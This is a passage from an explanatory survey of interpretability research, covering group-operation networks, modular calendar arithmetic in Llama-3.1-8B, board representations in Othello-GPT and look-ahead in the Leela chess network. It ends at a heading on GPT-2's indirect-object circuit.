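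A neuron can test whether the answer belongs to a set without working out the answer. For example, the set might contain the permutations that move card 1 to position 3. The answer is in this set if y moves card 1 to some intermediate position and x moves whatever is there to position 3. Suppose positions 1, 2 and 3 are assigned the numbers 2, 0 and −2. The neuron takes the number for the position where y puts card 1 and subtracts the number for the position from which x moves a card to position 3. If the result is zero, the two positions match and the answer is in the set; otherwise it is not. For five cards, 25 tests of this form are enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

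The network then favours the candidate that shares the most sets with the right answer. With three cards, this means counting how many cards end up in the same place:

| Candidate compared with the right answer | Number of candidates | Trace | Cards in the same place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Differs by swapping two cards | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Differs by moving all three cards | 2 | −1 | 0 |

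The number of matching cards is always one more than the trace, so the two are perfectly correlated. A researcher who checks a network's scores against the traces therefore can't tell whether it multiplied the matrices or only counted matching cards. Stander and colleagues proved that a similar correlation holds for other families of cosets.

The ablation results also fit both accounts. Stander and colleagues couldn't find the other two kinds of evidence, the lookup table and the matrix multiplication, except in one trivial case. In that case, each permutation's matrix is a single number, 1 for even permutations (those made with an even number of swaps) and −1 for odd ones. The network does store and multiply these numbers.

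They found direct evidence of cosets in the neurons. For each neuron, they searched all the subgroups (156 for five objects and 1,455 for six) for the one whose cosets best explained the neuron's activity. With that many subgroups to choose from, a loose fit could easily arise by chance, but in most neurons the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total variation.

They also intervened on 128 networks trained on five objects:

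| Intervention | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% |
| Replace the ReLU step with an absolute value | 100%, with a lower loss |

The sign reversals don't distinguish well between the accounts. If a network multiplied two matrices, reversing both signs would cancel out, and reversing one would turn the best score into the worst. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value is a much better test. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs, so a coset neuron outputs zero for half of the mismatches, and the network needs other neurons to detect them. With an absolute value, each neuron would respond to every mismatch, so the coset account predicts that the network would improve, while the matrix account gives no reason to expect this.

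### What the two accounts have in common

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both sides had missed. The matrices in a representation can shuffle a small set of points among themselves, as the triangle's matrices do with its corners, and the network's weights contain such points. The matrices matter because they determine how the points move, and the permutations that move one given corner to another form a coset, which is why cosets appear.

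In their account, each neuron handles a pair of corners, P and Q. It compares the height of the corner that y moves Q to with the height of the corner that x moves to P, both measured along a fixed direction. The difference is zero if xy moves Q to P. Otherwise the neuron may activate, which lowers the scores of candidate answers that move Q to P. For three cards, if the corners' heights are 1, 0 and −1, the nine neurons together give the right answer a score of 2 and each of the other five candidates a score of 0.5 or −1.

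The numbers that Stander and colleagues found in their coset neurons correspond to these heights. On this account, Chughtai and colleagues were right about which representations matter, and Stander and colleagues were right that the neurons compare cosets. But the claim that the network multiplies the two matrices to reach its answer does not hold, because these neurons can work without the product. This dispute, too, was partly about the level of description and partly about whether the network computes a particular intermediate result.

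*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) treats the two descriptions as reconciled. It uses representation theory to calculate, before training, which part of the input space a network would need for permutations of five objects. Of the 120 dimensions, two sets of 16 qualified. A network confined to one of these sets from the start generalised after a median of 150 training steps instead of 64,050. This confirms that the representations identify the information the network needs. It gives no reason to prefer matrix multiplication, because the 25 questions about where cards go also involve just one of these sets, plus a constant.

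### Proving accuracy from an explanation

Wu and colleagues also tested their explanation by using it to prove that a network is accurate, which none of the earlier work had done. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of inputs, and a computer can measure the accuracy exactly by trying them all, which requires no understanding of the network. Someone who understands the network should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less work, for example by using a symmetry to cover many pairs at once.

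Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the right answer's score is above the next best. It then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. Wherever this limit is too small to close the gap, the real network must be right. A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the program checks everything against the real weights. It would produce only a weak one, such as "at least 0%".

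The program ran three times as fast as checking every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. When Wu and colleagues used only the matrix or coset explanation, they couldn't get a useful guarantee faster than by checking every pair. This supports their view that the earlier explanations were incomplete, although a better program might derive stronger guarantees from them.

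For the other 55% of networks, the guarantee was weaker than 95%. Those networks may work differently, or the program's limit on the error may have been too loose, and the result alone doesn't show which. A strong guarantee also doesn't rule out other explanations. For the toy system, "double, then add two" and "add one, then double" would both lead to a proof that every answer is right.

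## Calendar questions in Llama-3.1-8B

Language models trained on ordinary text can often answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" This is modular addition, the task researchers gave small networks, but with a modulus of 12 instead of 59 or 113. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that several language models represent weekdays and months as points on a circle, in calendar order. This suggested that a model might answer by moving around the circle, much as the clock account describes.

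Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many directions, only a few of them active at once. They grouped similar directions and plotted the activations within each group. To test whether models use the circles, they ran Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the token for the day or month, they moved the activation to another day's or month's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation. They concluded that the models use the circles to do modular addition.

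The intervention shows that the model reads the named month from the circle, but not how it then computes the answer. Suppose an experimenter moves the representation of "August" to October's position and the answer changes from February to April. The model may have rotated around the circle from October, but any other correct method would also give April.

### Rotation or ordinary addition

Two years later, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested the rotation hypothesis on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta with 32 layers. They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

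On a circle of 12 months, each month is a step of 30 degrees. August is at 240 degrees, and adding six months, or 180 degrees, gives 420. That is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of February. A model that adds 8 and 6 by ordinary addition has to represent 14, but a model that rotates does not, because 14 and 2 are the same point on the circle.

Ordinary numbers can lie on circles too. A circle with a period of 10 records a number's last digit, for example, and one with a period of 2 records whether the number is odd or even. In this table, a number's position on each circle is its remainder after division by the period:

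| Period | 6 | 8 | 14 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The circles of 5 and 10 distinguish 14 from 2, and the circle of 12 doesn't.

### Where the model combines its inputs

Feucht and colleagues first looked for the layer that combines the month with the number of months to add. They used distributed alignment search to learn which directions to patch at the last token of the prompt. Just before the MLP in layer 18, patching the named month changed the answer as predicted in 93% of tests, and patching the number did so in 97.5%. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the named month fell by about 80 percentage points, while patching the answer worked in 85% of tests. Questions about weekdays and hours, and plain sums such as 6 + 8, showed a similar change at the same layer.

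This MLP therefore seems to combine the inputs, but either algorithm could do that. Even the 85% for the answer is ambiguous, because inserting either 14 or February would lead to February.

If the model found the answer by rotating around the circle of months, the answer should appear on that circle as soon as the model has computed it. Feucht and colleagues could find a circle for the named month at its token across the layers. At the last token, they couldn't reliably find one for the answer until layers 22 to 25. This is evidence against rotation, but their probe used only the five directions in which the activations varied most, so it could have missed a circle in directions where they varied less.

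*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu et al., 2026) gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. The researchers gave the same model two dates, such as January 13 and March 13, and asked which date is as far from May 13 as those two are from each other. They split the last token's activation into parts that depend on one month, on a pair of months or on all three together. From about layer 18, the three-way part varied with the answer modulo 12, and removing it sharply reduced accuracy. Their question never states the number of months, so the model may solve it differently. An experimenter could compare the two findings by patching the three-way part into a plain addition prompt and checking whether the model ever outputs a number above 12.

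### Swapping sums between prompts

In their most informative test, Feucht and colleagues patched layer-18 activations from a month question into a plain addition prompt, using only the directions they had found for the answers to the two tasks. "Two months after January" and "seven months after August" are both March. If the model rotates, both questions should supply the same position on the month circle, but if it adds, the first should supply 3 and the second 15.

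The patched prompts gave different numbers for such pairs, as expected if the model adds. Over all the month questions, the model output the predicted sum, or 100 more than it, in over 60% of cases, and it never output a month. If the model used rotation, there would be no reason to expect 15 from a question whose answer is March, so this result strongly favors addition over rotation.

The patch might have carried over the 7 and the 8, with the model then adding them while processing the addition prompt. The sharp fall in the success rate for patching the named month makes this unlikely, because by then the inputs were no longer in a form the experimenters could swap. Alternatively, the model might compute 15 as a by-product and find March in some other way.

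The reverse patch addresses this second objection. Inserting the layer-18 activations for 6 + 8 into any month question should make the model answer "February". This worked about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly, and the equivalent patches for weekdays and hours succeeded at least 40% of the time. Errors on the patched month questions also became more common as the sum grew, closely matching the model's errors on ordinary questions. This suggests that the model converts sums to months the same way without patching.

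The model's mistakes fit this two-step account. When it answered a month question wrongly, patching into an addition prompt still revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases. For example, it could reach 30 for "twenty months after October" and then fail to convert that to June.

In the accuracy figures below, the model also does worse when an answer runs past the end of the cycle. The first column covers steps of up to one full cycle, and the other two cover steps of up to two cycles.

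| Task | Up to one cycle | Sum stays within the cycle | Sum runs past the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 100% | 61% |

Feucht and colleagues count the model's greater difficulty with questions that run past the end of the cycle as evidence against rotation, because on a circle, going from November to March is no harder than going from January to May. This evidence is weaker than the patching, since those questions also tend to involve larger numbers, and the pattern may depend on the model and the wording. Engels and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B 144 month questions, 78 of which run past December, and it got 143 right. They counted only the model's preferred month, ignoring any other word it might have produced.

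### Circles of 2, 5 and 10

To find out how the model represents the sum, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain addition, trying every period from 1 to 150. The clearest circles had periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. Longer periods gave a strong but blurred signal, and the researchers picked 50 and 100 from among them because they suit base 10. Using the same probes, they also found circles in the activations for months, weekdays and hours.

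A clock for 12 months can use periods of 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and 2, so period 2 is consistent with rotation. Periods of 5 and 10 don't fit such a clock. But probes trained on plain addition can't rule out an additional circle that exists only for calendar months.

The neurons that write the answer are better evidence. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in the layer-18 MLP whose output lay largely along the answer directions, using a cutoff they chose by eye. They found 28 for addition, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. All 16 neurons they found for months, all 15 for weekdays, and 25 of the 26 for hours were among these 28. Each neuron's activity varied with one of the six periods, and the neuron wrote to the circle with the same period.

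The researchers then set either these neurons or all the others in the same MLP to zero. The unchanged model's scores differ slightly from those in the previous table.

| Task | Unchanged | Without the 28 | With only the 28 in that MLP | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, up to 7 days | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months, up to 12 months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours, up to 24 hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
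| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

So all four tasks depend on the same few neurons. The model still does better than chance without them, which means other components can supply part of the answer.

Each neuron in this MLP multiplies two readings of the residual stream, each with its own weights. In about 17 of the 28, one reading depends mostly on the hour, day or month and the other on the number to add. For example, one reading in a period-5 neuron is high when the hour is a multiple of five, and the other is high when the number to add leaves remainder 1. The neuron then pushes the activation in a fixed direction on the period-5 circle. Together, the pushes from several neurons point to the remainder of the sum. For four hours after 18:00, the sum is 22, so they point to 0 on the period-2 circle and to 2 on the period-5 and period-10 circles. The model therefore adds on these circles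 rather than on the circle of hours.

The two neurons with period 2 show why short periods are useful. When Feucht and colleagues removed just these two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring odd answers when the right answer was even, and vice versa.

### What remains unexplained

One puzzling result is that patching "six months after August" into an addition prompt made 114 more likely as well as 14, and sometimes more likely than 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the extra 100 appears because the model doesn't need to represent hundreds when it answers calendar questions. The circles couldn't represent hundreds anyway, because all six periods divide evenly into 100, which puts 14 and 114 at the same position on every circle. The model must use something else to tell them apart in plain addition.

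The steering experiments also needed implausibly large changes. To make the model answer "June", the researchers set the sum to 6 on several circles at once, but this worked well only when they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. Even then, it largely failed for "three months after January", though it worked for "seven months after January". *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, where some of the researchers work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

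The weekday results required a further assumption because a week can start on different days, while months and hours have an accepted numbering. With Monday as 1, the patched sums came out four too high, so the researchers treated Monday as 5. Steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They chose both numberings after seeing the results and can't explain either. The ablations still show that weekday questions use the addition neurons, but the month and hour questions are much better evidence about the sums themselves.

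Nobody has yet worked out how the model turns 14 into February. It might subtract 12, look up the answer for each sum, or use the circle that appears in layers 22 to 25. Feucht and colleagues left this step for future work, although it seems to cause many of the model's mistakes. They also studied only one model and only questions that count forwards. Later papers such as *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) and *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) cite the finding without disputing it, but these citations don't show that it holds in other models.

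### What the circle was evidence of

The circle of months exists, and the intervention by Engels and colleagues is good evidence that models use it to identify the named month. But the circle's existence was poor evidence for rotation, because a model would probably have the circle even if it didn't use rotation. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* notes that such shapes can follow from symmetries in the statistics of language. For example, text about August probably resembles text about July and September more than text about February, and a model that learned these similarities could place the months in a circle without doing any arithmetic.

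Engels and colleagues also found the circles in GPT-2, which got only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions right, about what guessing would achieve. Finding the circle therefore does little to distinguish rotation from ordinary addition (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

The circle may also be less continuous than it looks. Engels and colleagues reported that "very early on Monday" moves Monday's representation towards Sunday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activation along the circle barely changed the hour that the model predicted for an event. When the activation was moved steadily around the circle in an early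 layer, the output changed in steps, with little change near each weekday. The circle behaves like seven separate states in a ring. This undermines the idea that every point on the circle means something, but it doesn't refute rotation, because a model could still rotate by whole days among the seven states.

Other orderly structures also had little effect on the output. In Arora and colleagues' task, part of the activation tracked the difference between the second and third months, which the answer doesn't require. Removing that part hardly changed accuracy, and control prompts suggested that it appears only because both months are in the text. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) describes a similar result for numbers, which language models represent on curves but compare by size along straight directions.

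### How the model adds 6 and 8

Cross-task patching shows that the model reaches 14, but not which method of addition it uses. Researchers had already proposed two accounts of how language models add ordinary numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argued that models use the clock algorithm. They described each number with a straight line for its size and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which together form a kind of helix specified by only nine values. The line could help distinguish 14 from 114, which have the same position on every circle. In GPT-J, an older open model, replacing a number's activation with its fitted helix restored most of the effect of the real activation, scoring 7.2 on their measure against 8.3 for the real activation. The best general-purpose summary of the same size scored 6.1. They also found that certain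 MLPs take in the helices for the two inputs and produce one for the sum.

This is strong evidence for the helix but weaker evidence for the clock, because the pizza algorithm also ends with the sum on a circle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step in which the model multiplies sines and cosines. They also report that the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models they tested, and say the clock may be one of several methods a model uses together.

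Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, proposed that models instead combine many simple rules, which they called a "bag of heuristics". In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. One neuron responded to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and made those answers more likely. The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into types by rule. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points on the questions its rule covered, and by less on other questions.

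The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 4 follows a simple rule, and it could also be part of a period-10 circle. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people defined the neuron types, so sorting a neuron into one doesn't show that it works alone. Feucht and colleagues' neurons fit the circle account better in one respect, because neurons with the same period combine to point to the right remainder, which we would have no reason to expect from an unordered collection of rules. But those 28 neurons are all in one layer, and the model still gets 24% of additions right without them. Claude also combines several partial answers when it adds, using separate pathways for the rough size and the last digit.

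Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this is typical of language models, whose answers come from parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others. If they are right, the evidence for both the helix and the heuristics can be sound. An experimenter would then have to measure how much each mechanism contributes to the answer, for example by removing the circles and the range-detecting neurons separately and then together.

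## Board states and future moves in game-playing networks

Board games are useful for this kind of research because a program can compute the correct position after any sequence of moves, which researchers can then compare with what a network represents. Two well-known claims based on such comparisons are that a network trained on lists of Othello moves keeps track of the board and that a chess network looks ahead. There is good evidence that both networks use these representations, but how they compute them is less clear.

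### Reading the board from Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million random games. The training data contained only lists of squares such as "A4", without the board or the rules. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that opened on C5, one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of only 0.02% on games outside its training data.

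Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. Probes that were small neural networks got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network, so the probes weren't just computing the board themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that the game-playing network represents the board nonlinearly.

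This conclusion depended on how they had labelled the discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), and linear probes then worked almost perfectly:

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
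| Small neural network | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The labels matter because "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. To get the colour, a probe has to compute the XOR of "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is, which no linear probe can do. A linear probe can still recognise empty squares. About 53% of squares are empty, so getting those right and guessing the colours of the rest would give an accuracy of about 76%, close to what the linear probe achieved. If nobody had tried the "mine" and "yours" labels, researchers might still believe that Othello-GPT has no linear representation of the board.

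### Changing the board

To find out whether the network uses this representation, Li and colleagues altered its activations until the probe's output matched a board with one disc changed. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each legal move it missed and each illegal move it included. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

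Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer. Changing a disc's owner left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

The impossible boards are a particularly good test because no sequence of moves produces them. Othello-GPT predicted the right moves for these boards, which it couldn't have done just by learning which moves are legal after each familiar sequence. It must therefore work out the moves from something very like a board. These results don't show how it gets the board from the list of moves.

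### One general update or many narrow rules

A programmer would store the board and update it after every move by placing the new disc, searching in all eight directions and flipping the trapped discs. Nanda and colleagues found what looks like evidence of this algorithm. A linear probe could read which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of those discs made the network's predictions better match a board on which that disc hadn't flipped, reducing the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

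However, Othello-GPT can't be computing the board by updating it one move at a time. At each layer, a transformer can use only what earlier layers have computed about previous moves. Each update would therefore take at least one more layer, and a full game would need about 60, but Othello-GPT has eight. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes can decode the board even in a version with one layer, which can't carry out a chain of updates.

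The network could instead combine many narrow rules, like the "bag of heuristics" that some researchers have proposed for arithmetic. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier research that becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, and then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This neuron handles only part of one row, whereas a general update would work anywhere on the board. Its activation also doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be wrong and other neurons will have to correct it.

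Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each MLP neuron, they trained a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. Trees using at most four questions per prediction explained over 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

To test the rules, they took two patterns that can make a given square legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They picked one at random and ablated the neurons whose rules covered it. As a control, they used positions that contained only the other pattern. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, the ablation reduced the square's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with the chosen pattern and 0.8% of the controls. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but in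 most positions other components make up for much of the loss.

The rules fit best in layers 5 and 6, where the network turns the board into legal moves, and less well in the earlier layers, where it works out the board. Singh and colleagues also cite research on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, which their rules don't cover. So the evidence for narrow rules is stronger for how the network chooses legal moves than for how it computes the board.

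Othello-GPT doesn't always seem to need the whole board to find legal moves. From about the 30th move, Nanda and colleagues increasingly found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the board was complete. A growing share of the empty squares are legal moves by then, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, leaving 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. The network probably has at least two ways of finding legal moves and uses both in the same position.

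### Tests of the "world model"

Researchers often call the board representation a "world model", and several have tested how well the description fits. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that all of them learned very similar board features. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the original experiments. It shows that the finding isn't peculiar to one network, but the networks could still compute the same representation in different ways.

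In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use an invented game to show that predicting legal moves is weak evidence that a network has recovered a game. Players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and a move is legal unless the column is full. A model that picks columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. Move sequences should allow the same future moves if they lead to the same board, and should eventually allow different ones if they lead to different boards. They report that Othello networks can do very well on the usual measures and still be far from recovering the game by this standard. Networks trained on random games, like the one used in most of the interpretability work, do better than those trained on real games.

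In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks further on a few labelled games, and looked at how they labelled the rest. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same position, and should usually separate different positions. Instead, the networks tended to group positions by their legal next moves. Perhaps they never represented the full board. But we would also expect this result if Othello-GPT computes the board in its middle layers and by its final layers keeps mostly what it needs for the next move, since further training builds on whatever is easiest to reuse.

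Evidence from chess is less favourable. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on lists of chess moves and programmed opponents to provoke them into illegal replies. Every network made some. One opponent always chose the move after which a linear probe decoded the board least accurately. If the networks relied on the decoded board, this opponent should have caused more illegal replies than one that moved at random. It caused fewer in all twelve networks trained on random games. In one of them, it succeeded in 54% of games, compared with 67% for the random opponent. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards play no causal role in most of their networks. But their probes read only the last layer, whereas the successful Othello interventions began earlier, so the networks may use a board representation that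 this test missed.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network receives the current position as input, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the board. It picks a move in a single pass through 15 layers, yet plays far better than most amateurs. It may work out what will happen after a move, or it may recognise promising patterns, as an experienced player can see that a sacrifice will work without calculating why.

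Jenner and colleagues wanted positions in which pattern recognition was unlikely to be enough. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with one winning line. They kept about 22,500 that Leela solved, that a much smaller network did poorly on, and in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. In one, White's knight moves to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. Jenner and colleagues call these the first, second and third moves.

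Their first experiment used patching. Leela treats each square as a token, so it has separate activations for h4 and g6. In each puzzle, the researchers changed the position slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked but the smaller network's choice barely changed. They then copied activations from the changed position into a run on the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the winning move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most sensitive other square, excluding the first move's target and the altered square, had an effect less than a third as large in log odds.

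So Leela's choice of the first move also depends on information stored at squares that move doesn't involve. But a network that had learned to recognise a vulnerable king and an open path for the rook could also store important information at h4. The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, which is surprising if Leela calculates the line move by move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply was too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse.

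One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's target square back to the first's (from h4 to g6 in the example). In over 10% of puzzles, setting the single attention weight between those squares to zero was enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero usually had a much smaller effect.

Other heads connect squares that a particular piece can move between. In puzzles that continued past the third move, the researchers stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information away from that move's target square. This had an effect of the same size in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces did little. This result is the hardest to explain as simple pattern recognition, because Leela seems to use information about what the piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.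 However, a sufficiently detailed pattern could still include the squares that the piece would attack.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" describes a probe trained on the chess network Leela to predict where the third move would land. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random weights, so it can't have worked out the answer alone. However, the puzzles all had one winning line, and Leela had solved them all. A network that recognised "sacrifice the knight, then mate with the rook" as one familiar pattern, without looking ahead, would probably encode the rook's destination too.

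### What agreement between methods adds

Jenner and colleagues argue that their three lines of evidence together strongly suggest look-ahead. Agreement between methods is most informative when they would go wrong for different reasons. A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, a patch can disrupt processing unrelated to the hypothesis, and a researcher can misjudge what a head does after looking at a few examples. These errors would be unlikely to all point to the same square, so the combined results are good evidence that Leela represents where the third move will land and uses this to choose the first.

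Agreement among the findings helps much less against a rival explanation that predicts all of them. Suppose each finding is twice as likely under look-ahead as under pattern recognition. Three independent findings would give a likelihood ratio of 8 and raise the probability of look-ahead from 50% to 89%. But if any network that stores the third move's square would produce all three, the second and third findings add almost nothing to the first, and the probability stays near 67%. The experiments also aren't fully independent, since they use the same puzzles and the researchers modelled the probe on the layer-12 head.

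Most of these interventions also measured only how much less likely the winning move became. A more informative test would be to insert a different third move and check whether Leela switches to the first move that prepares it, as the Othello experiments did with altered boards.

### Longer and alternative lines of play

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to later moves. Probes decoded the fifth move's target square less accurately than the third's and could barely decode the seventh's. The mechanism also depended heavily on the kind of puzzle. The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, as in the knight sacrifice. The second move is such a capture in 83% of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, and their results were also weaker in the rest. A different head seemed to play a similar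 role in longer puzzles that didn't end in checkmate.

This variety might suggest a collection of specialised patterns, although Cruz also found that the layer-12 head responded to the same arrangement of target squares whether it occurred in moves 1 to 3 or moves 3 to 5. A general procedure would reuse its steps in this way, but a pattern detector could respond this way too.

To study whether Leela compares several lines as well as looking ahead along one, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two first moves. Patching the target square of one line's *third* move often made the other line's *first* move more likely. This is consistent with Leela comparing where the two lines lead, but competition between two recognised patterns could have the same effect. Cruz says that these experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern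 matching, and suggests testing positions absent from the training data or chess with slightly different rules.

### Solutions that Leela finds and then rejects

All of this research used puzzles that Leela gets right. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles it gets wrong. They read a choice of move from every layer by removing what the later layers add. Using selection rules similar to Jenner and colleagues', they found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the winning move was the top choice in some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Leela solved 23,601 puzzles.

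The look-ahead experiments gave similar results when repeated on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target was again unusually important, and so was the attention weight linking it to the first move's target. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

Leela's final choices were usually more cautious than the solutions. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line included a sacrifice, and in 68% Leela played a quiet move instead of the winning one. Yet another of the network's outputs, which estimates the chances of winning, favoured the correct move 97% of the time. Across the late layers, the preferred moves increasingly protected Leela's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations in layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten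 puzzles.

This doesn't prove that caution caused the original errors. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices, so making Leela bolder should help whether or not it had already found the answer. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela with the same change solved 34% of those that no layer had solved before. The location of the failure is more direct evidence of an override, because in 63% of forgotten puzzles the correct move was still the top choice just before the final MLP.

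An intermediate layer might also have found the winning move without look-ahead, because earlier layers tend to favour checks and captures, and most of these solutions begin with one. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the next-to-last layer ranked the right move first. Removing the single attention weight in layer 12 displaced the right move from first place in 30% of them. Look-ahead seems to have been essential in those cases, while in the rest, other computations may also have favoured the move.

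The training objective doesn't explain the errors either. Leela's network is trained to imitate the results of a search, so the objective would explain them if the search also favored the cautious moves. But when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93% of the search effort went to the correct move. Positions like these probably never came up in training, and caution is sensible in most of the positions that did. The final layer also improves Leela's play overall. Its tournament rating falls from about 2,270 to 1,670 when its moves are taken from the second-to-last layer instead.

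An algorithm can therefore be active in a network without determining the output. A wrong move is only weak evidence that Leela didn't look ahead, just as a wrong month was weak evidence that Llama hadn't added correctly. A researcher who had correctly identified look-ahead but didn't know about the later preference for safety would have mispredicted Leela's move in thousands of these puzzles.

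## Analysts' choices and confirmation bias in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, the model in Makelov and colleagues' patching experiments, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object, as most readers would. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this answer to a circuit of attention heads. Many researchers have since reanalysed the same model and task, which makes it a good case for studying how much a finding depends on what the analysts expected and which methods they chose.

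### The indirect-object circuit

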